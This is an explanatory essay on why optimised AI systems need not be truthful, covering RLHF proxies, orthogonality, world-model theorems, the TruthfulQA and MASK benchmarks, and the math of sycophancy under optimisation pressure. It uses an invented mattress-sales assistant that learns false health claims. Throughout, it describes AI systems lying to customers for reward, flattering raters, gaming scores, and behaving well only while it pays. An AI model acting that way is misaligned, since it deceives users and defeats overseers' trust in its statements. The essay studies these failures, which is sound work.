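# Why a capable AI can excel at objectives that have little to do with truth

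## What does it mean for an AI's objective to have little to do with truth?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies train it by repeatedly adjusting it so that its output does better on some measure. A system's *objective* is the quantity that training or selection pushes it to increase. This might be the output's resemblance to human writing, the ratings that users give, the sales that follow a conversation, or the number of tests that a piece of code passes. None of these is the same as truth, but some go along with it much of the time, since people tend to dislike advice that turns out wrong, and code that rests on a false assumption tends to crash. When a system becomes very good at increasing one of these quantities, the accuracy of its statements depends on how that quantity relates to the facts.

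Developers can seldom directly measure what they want. A company that wants a helpful assistant has no formula for helpfulness, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a user's rating. The gap between helpfulness and the rating matters more under stronger *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a process selects outputs for a high score. There is almost no pressure when a program writes one reply and sends it, but a lot when it writes a thousand and sends the one with the highest score, or when developers train it on that score for weeks.

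### How training works

Training usually has two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, and the objective is to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. The resulting model imitates human writing. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives a small example. The researchers, who were in Oxford, England, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 where the closest supermarket was, and it answered that the shop was on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. This answer is quite good as a continuation of American text, but it was wrong for someone in Oxford.

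The second stage, *post-training*, refines the imitator for use, and much of it is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which outputs that earn a higher reward become more likely. Evans and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. The model receives a prompt and generates some text. Part of the time it tries a wording other than the one that currently looks best, because the result may be informative.
2. A reward signal comes back for that text.
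3. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it produces more text of the kind that scored well, and the loop returns to the first step.

The loop is the same whatever supplies the reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings, or from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict which outputs raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks that require a correct answer, such as mathematics and code. In that method, the reward comes from a *grader*, an automatic process that scores the output, for instance by running tests on a program. The reward can also come from what people do after seeing the output, such as clicking on a headline, donating to a campaign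 or buying a product.

Suppose a shop trains an AI sales assistant and rewards it only for making sales. The assistant has four things it can tell a customer about a mattress. The sale rates below are invented.

| Statement | Kind | Sales per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| It is 25 centimetres thick. | True and dull | 2 |
| You can return it within 100 nights for a full refund. | True and appealing | 8 |
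| The label is on the left side. (It is on the right.) | False and dull | 2 |
| Doctors have proved that it cures back pain. | False and appealing | 12 |

Suppose the assistant starts by using all four statements equally often, and each round of training multiplies a statement's share by its sale rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real algorithms are more complicated but push in the same direction. After one round, the back-pain claim makes up 50% of what the assistant tells customers, the refund offer 33%, and the two dull statements about 8% each. After ten rounds, the back-pain claim is at 98%, and the refund offer, which was true and sold mattresses well, is below 2%. In this example, greater optimisation pressure means running ten rounds instead of one. Nobody in the shop and no step in the training checked what doctors have proved.

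### The objective on paper and the objective in the model

The shop in this example gets exactly what it specified, but that is not guaranteed. The *specified objective* is the one that developers wrote down or built into the training signal. The *learned objective* is the one that the trained system actually pursues, and it may differ from the specified one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a reward and the behaviour it taught drifted from what the developers intended. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit got worse in later models. The company traced it to a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs to the same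 task without those words. The developers wanted playfulness, but their proxy for it happened to score goblins highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of failure *goal misspecification*, meaning that the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks later training helped spread the habit, because some of it reused text the model had written. *Goal misgeneralisation* is when a system learns a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly pursues it in new situations. A verbal tic is hardly a goal, so this is at most a small-scale example. Still, it shows why the wording of a reward is poor evidence of what a model has learned from it. A developer could specify "give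 true answers" and get a system that gives the answers its checker accepts.

### Truthfulness, honesty and AI lies

Two words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms need separating. For Evans and colleagues, a system is *truthful* if, whenever it states something, that thing is true. A system is *honest* if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing. In their notation, for every statement S:

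- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the world, and honesty on whether it matches the speaker's beliefs. A system is *undeluded* if it believes only what is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never states anything trivially meets all three definitions, so developers must also ask for useful answers. Because anyone who makes many statements will occasionally be wrong, Evans and colleagues use "truthful" even for systems that rarely state falsehoods, but reserve "honest" for systems that are completely honest.

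A statement can be honest and false. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes and that other staff know to be wrong. She has been honest, although one might well feel that the company has lied. A statement can also be true and dishonest. A salesman who thinks that a mattress contains no wool tells a customer that it does, in order to please her, and it turns out that the factory switched to wool last month. What he told her was true and he did not believe it. (Philosophers disagree about whether to call this a lie. On some accounts a lie has to be false.)

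This sense of truthfulness is deliberately narrow. It doesn't rule out statements that are literally true but misleading, as when the assistant mentions the refund but leaves out a large return fee. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid such statements too, but they doubt that anyone could write a precise standard for this. Truthfulness is also narrower than *intent alignment*, which means trying to do what the system's principal (the person or body it acts for) wants.

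Honesty is the harder of the two to apply to a machine, because someone has to decide what the machine believes. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good way of ascribing beliefs would predict how the system behaves where it acts competently, and would correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. They leave open whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs at all. That difficulty shapes their definition of an AI *lie*: a false statement that a process has strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation towards making it true. Unlike the usual human definition, this one doesn't require the speaker to disbelieve the statement or intend to deceive. For a program with no interests of its own, "benefit" most naturally means a higher score on its objective.

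This definition classifies the two false statements about the mattress differently. The one about the label is a mistake, because nothing selected for it and training is removing it. The back-pain claim is a lie, because training selected it for the sales it produced, regardless of whether it was false. Evans and colleagues also offer a more exact test, based on what the speaker would have said if circumstances had been different. In a lie, the statement would change closely with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. The assistant would make the same claim if the mattress really did cure back pain, but if customers had stopped trusting doctors, training would have settled on a different claim about the same mattress.

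An AI system can learn to produce falsehoods without anyone intending to deceive. Evans and colleagues describe an owner who sets a system to maximise clicks and never considers that falsehoods might be a good way of getting them. The system may have only a dim grasp of what makes a statement true or false. It only needs to be able to generate a range of plausible falsehoods and generalise about which kinds of statement score well, and feedback from clicks then steers it towards the falsehoods that work. One may object that "lie" is the wrong word, since it implies blame and nobody meant any harm. They answer that the seller's lack of beliefs doesn't make the customer with the bad back any better off. They also expect that in practice the owner will notice the falsehoods, and an owner who is getting plenty of clicks may have little reason to do anything about them.

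### Frankfurt's liar and the speaker who does not care

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction for human speech in *On Bullshit* (2005), first published as an essay in 1986. Frankfurt points out that a liar has to take an interest in the truth. He must think he knows what is true to invent a lie at all, and he must fit the lie in among the truths around it to make it effective. A bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether his statements are true, and picks them or makes them up to suit his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot, and isn't trying to change their view of American history.

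*Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) calls this attitude alethic indifference, meaning indifference to truth. An indifferent speaker's statements can still be true. Frankfurt compares them to counterfeits, which may be perfect copies but are still objectionable because of how they were made. The speaker can also know the facts, and he pays attention to them to the extent that they affect whether he will get away with what he says. For example, an AI sales assistant would sell few mattresses if it made claims that customers found unbelievable.

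By comparison, the terminology of Evans and colleagues seems a little odd. Their AI "lie", which involves little or no selection for truth, is closer to the speech of Frankfurt's indifferent speaker than to that of his liar, who is guided by the truth in order to hide it. The two accounts differ on true statements. When the assistant mentions the refund because refunds sell, it isn't lying in either sense, but the process that chose the statement selected for truth as little as the one that chose the back-pain claim.

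Several writers have since applied Frankfurt's idea to training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true statements or away from them. That is about right for the mattress loop but too strong for RLHF in general, since people who rate answers do mark down the errors they catch. Evans and colleagues argue that checking a statement takes time and effort, whereas anyone can tell at once whether it is witty or appealing. Truth therefore has some weight in the reward, but less as the facts get harder to check. How indifferent to truth a given model has become is partly an empirical matter, and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of how far a model's claims depend on its own beliefs.

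### Objectives that reward truth, ignore it or penalise it

Frankfurt observes that most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason, though often a weak one, not to make it. The pure liar that Saint Augustine described, who lies for the joy of it, treats falsity as a reason to make the statement, and the indifferent speaker doesn't treat it as a reason either way. Training objectives can likewise penalize falsity, reward it or give it no weight. The mattress shop can build any of the three by adding a term for truth to the score and making its weight positive, negative or zero.

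Without such a term, the score is the sale rate, and the objective ignores truth. The true statement about thickness and the false one about the label both score 2, so training treats them identically.

If the shop adds 5 points for every true statement, the refund offer rises to 13 and the back-pain claim stays at 12, so the same loop that favoured the false claim now favours the offer. With a bonus of only 3 points, the refund offer reaches 11 and the false claim still wins. The objective still rewards truth, but not enough to make up for the 4 extra sales that the falsehood brings in. A developer can therefore sincerely say that the reward includes accuracy and still end up with an assistant that makes the false claim to customers.

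Finally, suppose the shop deducts 1 point for every true statement. The wrong label position now scores 2 and the correct thickness 1, so being false is an advantage in itself. No shop would write such a rule, just as Augustine's liar is rare. A rule against particular truths is much easier to imagine. If the manager lowers the assistant's score whenever it admits that the springs sag after two years, the objective penalises truth about the springs, whatever it does on other subjects.

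An objective that ignores truth is harder to recognise from the outside than one that penalises it. If the refund offer had sold 15 mattresses per hundred customers instead of 8, the original loop, which rewarded only sales, would have produced an assistant that told nearly every customer something true. Its transcripts would have looked like those of an assistant rewarded for accuracy until the shop changed its refund policy. The assistant would then have kept making the old offer, though it was no longer true, because it still sold mattresses.

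## Why does greater capability not make a system truthful?

A better AI might not solve the mattress shop's problem. It would know more about mattresses and medicine and make fewer mistakes, but it might not pass on what it knew. A system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal, so greater ability doesn't automatically give it the goal of telling the truth. True beliefs are useful to it whatever its goal, because they help it choose what to do. But speaking is also an action, and the system may choose its words, like its other actions, for what they achieve.

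### Capability and goals can vary independently

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimal places of pi forever. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He thinks nobody can take scientific curiosity for granted in a superintelligence, and the same is surely true of a wish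 to tell others the truth.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The same caution applies here. The thesis allows for a highly capable system that is indifferent to truth, but how often such systems arise depends on how they are trained.

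Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a more fundamental objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first needs *general* intelligence, a greater degree of the human kind, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. The second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

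Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent Go program. According to the theory, the program can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. But it apparently can't work out that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They consider this distinction arbitrary. By their reasoning, an assistant clever enough to understand doctors and customers should also be clever enough to see that it ought not to deceive them.

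Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can have all of these thoughts and still keep its goal. To decide whether another goal would be better, a system needs a standard for comparing goals, and it uses its present goal as that standard. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will compare goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its present goal will usually produce the most. It could also conclude that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because following them isn't part of its goal. In the same way, the sales assistant could conclude that no doctor has proved the back-pain claim and go on making it.

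Häggström admits that this reply has a gap. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them, then a superintelligent system would abandon the paperclips, and his assumption that its goal is stable would be partly circular. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold, but doesn't rule it out. Bostrom answers that a system could still be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths.

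This dispute matters much less for truthfulness than for human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they warn that systems with only that kind could cause very significant damage. An assistant needs only instrumental intelligence to sell mattresses with false claims. Their objection would be reassuring only for a system that reflects on its goals, concludes that it should be honest and acts on that conclusion.

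Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. He thinks they need those values to pick out what is relevant, since an intelligence without them would face an impossibly large number of options. He is probably right that a pre-trained model is not neutral between goals. However, he also accepts that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, is a real problem. Human writing also contains many falsehoods, and later training can strengthen some of the values a model absorbed from it and weaken others.

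### Almost any goal makes true beliefs useful

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a precise version of the second step, that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

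In the mattress shop example, suppose the assistant has to choose between the false back-pain claim and the true refund offer, and that 40 of every 100 customers have a sore back. The invented sale rates below are consistent with the earlier averages of 12 and 8 sales per 100 customers.

| What the assistant says | Sales to the 40 with sore backs | Sales to the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
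| Doctors have proved that it cures back pain. | 12 (30% buy) | 0 (none buy) | 12 |
| You can return it within 100 nights. | 3.2 (8% buy) | 4.8 (8% buy) | 8 |

An assistant that can't tell which customers have sore backs does best by making the back-pain claim to everyone, and sells 12 mattresses. If it can find out for free, it makes the claim to the 40 who do and offers the refund to the other 60. It then sells 12 + 4.8 = 16.8 mattresses.

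The general proof works in the same way. Write f(j, k) for what action j contributes to the expected result when the evidence turns out to be k, as in the middle columns of the table. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each k and add up the results. Someone who doesn't look must pick a single action and add up its whole row. The first total can't be smaller than the second:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

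When one action is best whatever the evidence shows, the two sides are equal and the evidence is worth nothing. Suppose the assistant could also find out for free what doctors have proved about the mattress. The customers don't know what doctors have proved, so the sale rates and the best thing to say would stay the same. The goal of selling therefore gives the assistant a reason to learn about the customer's back, but no reason to learn whether its own claim is true.

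Good's result also rests on idealisations. The decision-maker must have coherent preferences and update its probabilities correctly, the evidence must be free, and looking at it must not change the outcomes of the available actions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" for reasons of this kind. Bostrom notes that the usual models also assume that agents can't see into each other's minds. A poker player who can't hide his reactions might do better not to know how bad his cards are. Similarly, a persuader whose listeners can detect insincerity might gain from believing its own falsehoods, and training for persuasion may weaken a model's ability to recognise what it has made up. Still, information generally helps when it can change a decision.

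### What the world-model theorems prove

Good's theorem describes what an ideal agent would prefer. It doesn't establish what a trained system has to learn, but researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two results about that. Both concern *world models*, which are a system's internal representations of how things are and what follows from its actions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and must keep doing well when its environment changes. They assume that its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best possible policy, stays below some limit δ across a large set of changes. They also assume that the decision doesn't alter the environment, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. Under these assumptions, someone who knew what the agent would do after each change could work out an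 approximate causal model of the environment, meaning what causes what and with what probabilities. For almost all such problems, the model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

The recovered causal model covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility, the quantity it is trying to increase. For the sales assistant, those would be the things that make customers buy. The model would include what doctors have proved only if customers were likely to find out.

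Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act step by step towards a goal. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of it and get from any state to any other, and the rules stay fixed. A goal can contain up to n sub-goals in sequence, and the agent's chance of achieving it is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that the agent's behaviour alone determines an estimate P̂ with

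|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate information about its world.

The proof relies on giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent has to favour the way that is more likely to work, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities, and a series of such choices narrows them down. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of this method recovered a model with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

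The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even when the probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Even a far-sighted agent may never need to learn about rare events. The theorem also does not prove that an agent uses its world model for planning, or that it knows what the model contains in any deeper sense. The 2025 proof requires the agent to see its whole environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove.

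### Does selection favour usefulness over truth?

A result from the study of evolution seems to contradict the second step. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of creature that choose between resources. The "truth" creature infers the most probable state of the world from what it perceives, then acts on the fitness value of that state. The "fitness-only" creature perceives only the average fitness each option offers.

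In an invented example, a red fruit is ripe 60% of the time. It is worth 6 points if ripe and nothing otherwise, while a green fruit is always worth 5. The truth creature assumes that the red fruit is ripe, eats it and averages 3.6 points. The fitness-only creature eats the green fruit and gets 5. According to the theorem, which covers all possible fitness functions and all prior probabilities of world states, the fitness-only strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of different perceptions a creature can have. That minimum is 78% with 10 perceptions and 98% with 100.

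The truth creature loses partly because it decides badly, settling on the likeliest state and ignoring the remaining 40% probability. One of Good's ideal agents would consider both possibilities and choose the green fruit. The theorem shows that a creature selected for a single payoff can do very well while representing only that payoff, but it doesn't show that accurate beliefs are a handicap.

Critics of Hoffman's argument have focused on its single payoff. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Manolo Martínez (2019) constructs a set of related counterexamples in which selection for usefulness produces accurate representations. He argues that Hoffman relies on an oversimplified picture of how an agent's information is connected to the world. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) point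 out that a person may consider using the same stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next. What the person sees doesn't change with the purpose, so it has to serve both. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

This fits the 2025 world-model theorem, which also requires competence at many goals. The second step therefore seems sound for general-purpose systems but weaker for narrow ones. A system that only had to raise one score might have few accurate beliefs about anything else, in which case making it honest would not make it truthful.

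### True beliefs need not reach the listener

These results concern what a system must know to act well, and none gives it a reason to share that knowledge. In the sore-back example, free information raised sales from 12 to 16.8 and cut the number of customers who heard the false claim from 100 to 40. The better-informed assistant was more truthful by that count, but the 60 people it stopped deceiving would not have bought because of the claim, and the assistant still deceived everyone on whom the claim worked.

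One may object that honesty is often profitable, since customers come back, compare notes and return bad products. Suppose the shop counts only mattresses that customers keep. Suppose also that two thirds of those who buy to cure back pain return their mattresses and, for simplicity, that everyone else keeps theirs. Making the back-pain claim to everybody now yields 4 lasting sales per hundred customers, while offering everybody the refund yields 8. An assistant that can't tell the customers apart will therefore offer them all the refund and say only true things.

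Suppose the assistant can now find out which customers have sore backs. Of those customers, 30% buy on hearing the claim and 10% keep the mattress, more than the 8% who would buy because of the refund. The assistant therefore goes back to deceiving the 40 with sore backs and offers the refund to the rest, which raises lasting sales from 8 to 8.8. In this case, greater knowledge led a truthful assistant to lie to two customers in five. Before it could tell customers apart, it had to treat them all alike, and telling everyone the truth produced more lasting sales than lying to everyone.

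Bostrom makes a similar point about safety in general. An agent may behave well because good behaviour currently serves its goal, then change abruptly when good behaviour no longer does. How often a system stops being truthful for this reason depends on how well people can check its statements and on whether what they find affects its score.

### TruthfulQA and the imitation of human falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) is the best-known early test of whether larger models are more truthful, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a popular wrong answer is that you'll get arthritis. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics.

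Human judges counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful, whereas many benchmarks reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance. To keep models from scoring well by evading questions, the researchers also scored whether answers were informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

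Lin and colleagues' explanation starts from pre-training. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts human text well should give that claim a high probability. A smaller model might not have learned the myth. Lin and colleagues call these errors *imitative falsehoods* and expected them to get worse as models became better at imitation.

The decline in truthfulness with model size could have more mundane explanations. Small models often gave vague answers, which are less likely to be false, but they also did better on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness didn't help. The wording of the questions might also have confused large models, particularly since the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 got right. To check this, they changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models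 did better than smaller ones on the new questions. The decline with size also appeared in model families that the researchers hadn't used to choose the questions.

If imitation was the cause, changing the objective should help more than making the model bigger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this. Before post-training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that most leading models scored highly on truthfulness benchmarks by 2025. The 2021 result is therefore not evidence that larger models today know less or repeat more myths.

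High scores on TruthfulQA are also limited evidence of truthfulness. The questions have been public since 2021 and may well be in training data. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules could pick the right answer in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without looking at the question.

### MASK separates what a model believes from what it says

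TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that believes a myth from one that repeats it despite believing it is false. Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built MASK to make that distinction. The benchmark normally establishes what a model believes by asking it without any pressure to lie. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages a false answer and compares the response with the belief. *Accuracy* is whether the belief is correct, and *honesty* is whether the model avoids contradicting its belief under pressure.

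With the mattress, a tester might first ask plainly whether doctors have proved that it cures back pain, and then ask again as a customer after telling the model that it works for the shop. If they have proved no such thing, there are four possible results:

| Answer without pressure | Answer to the customer | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
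| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

A test that scored only the answer to the customer would give full marks to the model in the bottom row and the same score to the two in the middle rows.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure in MASK's more than 1,500 examples. Some examples give the model a role in which it is convenient to deny a well-known fact. Others put private facts in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and encourage the model to tell the user a false story. In those cases the testers don't ask about the model's beliefs first, because the prompt already contains the facts. The rest test whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already produced, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation on request.

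Ren and colleagues found that, across a range of models, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest. Leading models that scored well on truthfulness benchmarks often lied under pressure. This is close to what the three-step argument predicts, since models' knowledge improved with scale but their tendency to report it did not.

The finding may not apply to current systems, because the models date from early 2025 or before. The situations were designed to invite lies, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model lies in ordinary use. Some of the lies also obeyed an operator's instructions, as when a model deceives a customer on a shop's orders, and larger models tend to be better at following instructions.

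Ren and colleagues also improved honesty with simple methods, including *representation engineering*, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity. The adjustment doesn't have to teach the model new facts, because MASK defines a lie as an answer that contradicts something the model already believes or has been told.

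## How does optimisation separate a high score from a true answer?

*Goodhart's law* is the usual warning about optimising a proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1969 and the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

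The adage is a bit too pessimistic. Raters mark down the errors they catch, so selecting for ratings should make a system somewhat more accurate, at least at first. How strongly one can select for ratings before they stop being a good guide to accuracy depends on which outputs score highest.

### The covariance identity

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. The paper's central identity holds for any trait an output can have, including truth.

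They start from the usual objective in RLHF, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the model as it was before this stage of training:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The *KL divergence* measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the base model's, and is zero when they are identical. The number β is the optimisation pressure, since a larger β means a smaller penalty. If nothing else constrains the new model, the probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

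new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Each output gets a weight, exp(β × reward), that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight over the base model's outputs, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The mattress loop multiplied each statement's share by its sale rate for ten rounds, which is the same formula with β set to 10 and the logarithm of the sale rate as the reward.

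Now let g be 1 for outputs that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's new frequency is the average of g × weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency gives the identity:

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's outputs, and is positive when outputs with the trait tend to have above-average weights. If a share p of the base outputs have the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without it, the same change equals

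p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the trait is being true. If true outputs have a higher average weight than false ones, the covariance is positive and optimisation makes true outputs more common. If they have a lower one, the covariance is negative and true outputs become rarer. If the averages are equal, the share of true outputs stays the same, although the particular truths and falsehoods may change.

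An objective that ignores truth can still have a negative covariance with it. The mattress shop's reward contained no term for truth, but its two true statements averaged 5 sales per hundred customers and its two false ones averaged 7. One round of training therefore lowered the share of true statements from 50% to about 42%. The covariance is zero at every level of pressure only if rewards have the same distribution among true and false outputs, which would be a coincidence.

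### Why weak pressure can help and strong pressure harm

In this invented example, a base model produces four kinds of output. A "tailored" falsehood is one that closely fits what the rater wants to hear.

| Output | Share in the base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True and plain | 50% | 1 |
| True and polished | 10% | 2 |
| False and plain | 30% | 0 |
| False and tailored | 10% | 3 |

True outputs earn 1.17 on average and false ones 0.75, so a developer who checked the average would conclude that the reward favours truth. The formula gives these results as the pressure increases:

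| Pressure (β) | Average reward | True outputs | Plain falsehoods | Tailored falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 61.2% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 59.4% | 16% | 24% |
| 1 | 2.01 | 47.6% | 7% | 46% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 18.4% | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 5.9% | 0% | 94% |

The row for β = 1 can be checked from the average weights, which are 3.50 among true outputs, 5.77 among false ones and 4.41 overall. The share of true outputs changes by 0.6 × 0.4 × (3.50 − 5.77) / 4.41, or about −0.124, so it falls from 60% to 47.6%.

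Weak pressure helps because exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward when β is small. The weight then rises almost in a straight line with the reward, so only the average rewards matter, and true answers have the higher average. As β grows, more and more of the total weight goes to the answer with the highest reward, which here is false.

The shares show this happening step by step. Shapira and colleagues prove that a small increase in pressure, from any level, changes a trait's frequency in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the outputs the model produces at that level. At first, most false outputs are plain, with a reward of zero. Optimisation removes these quickly, which raises the share of true outputs. But the remaining false outputs are increasingly tailored, so their average reward climbs. It overtakes the average for true outputs at a β of about 0.23, after which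 more pressure lowers the share of true outputs.

Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample with the opposite reversal. Sycophantic answers all score 1, while corrections usually score 0 and very occasionally score much higher. Weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic, but strong optimisation makes it less so. A developer therefore can't predict from the average reward whether heavy optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy.

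They also note that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model is confident in its own knowledge, which "effectively eliminates" the shift. This holds at moderate pressure but not in general. If only 1% of the base outputs in the example were false, split between plain and tailored in the same proportions as before, the share of true outputs would fall from 99% to 98.4% at β = 1 but to 80% at β = 3. With enough pressure, even a rare falsehood will take over if it has the top score, though it needs more pressure than a common one.

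### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, through *best-of-N sampling*, in which the user gets the highest-scoring of N answers from the base model. For each output, let U be the probability that a random answer from the base model scores no higher than it does. If there are no ties for the top score, the result of Shapira and colleagues is

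change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The weight is now U^(N−1) instead of the exponential. When N is large, this weight is close to zero except for outputs near the very top of the ranking, so those outputs determine the sign.

The four-output example has ties, because the model may write the same kind of answer twice, but we can still calculate the probability directly. The chosen answer is true unless at least one of the N answers is a tailored falsehood or all of them are plain falsehoods, so the probability that it is true is 0.9ᴺ − 0.3ᴺ. This is 60% with one answer and 72% with two, then falls to 59% with five, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

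Picking the higher-scoring of two answers improves truthfulness much more here than any value of β does, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A tailored falsehood ranks above a polished truth whether its reward is 3 or 300, and a plain truth always ranks above a plain falsehood. A developer who tried N = 2 and N = 3 would see truthfulness well above the starting point and might reasonably expect N = 20 to raise it further.

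### When the score leaves something out

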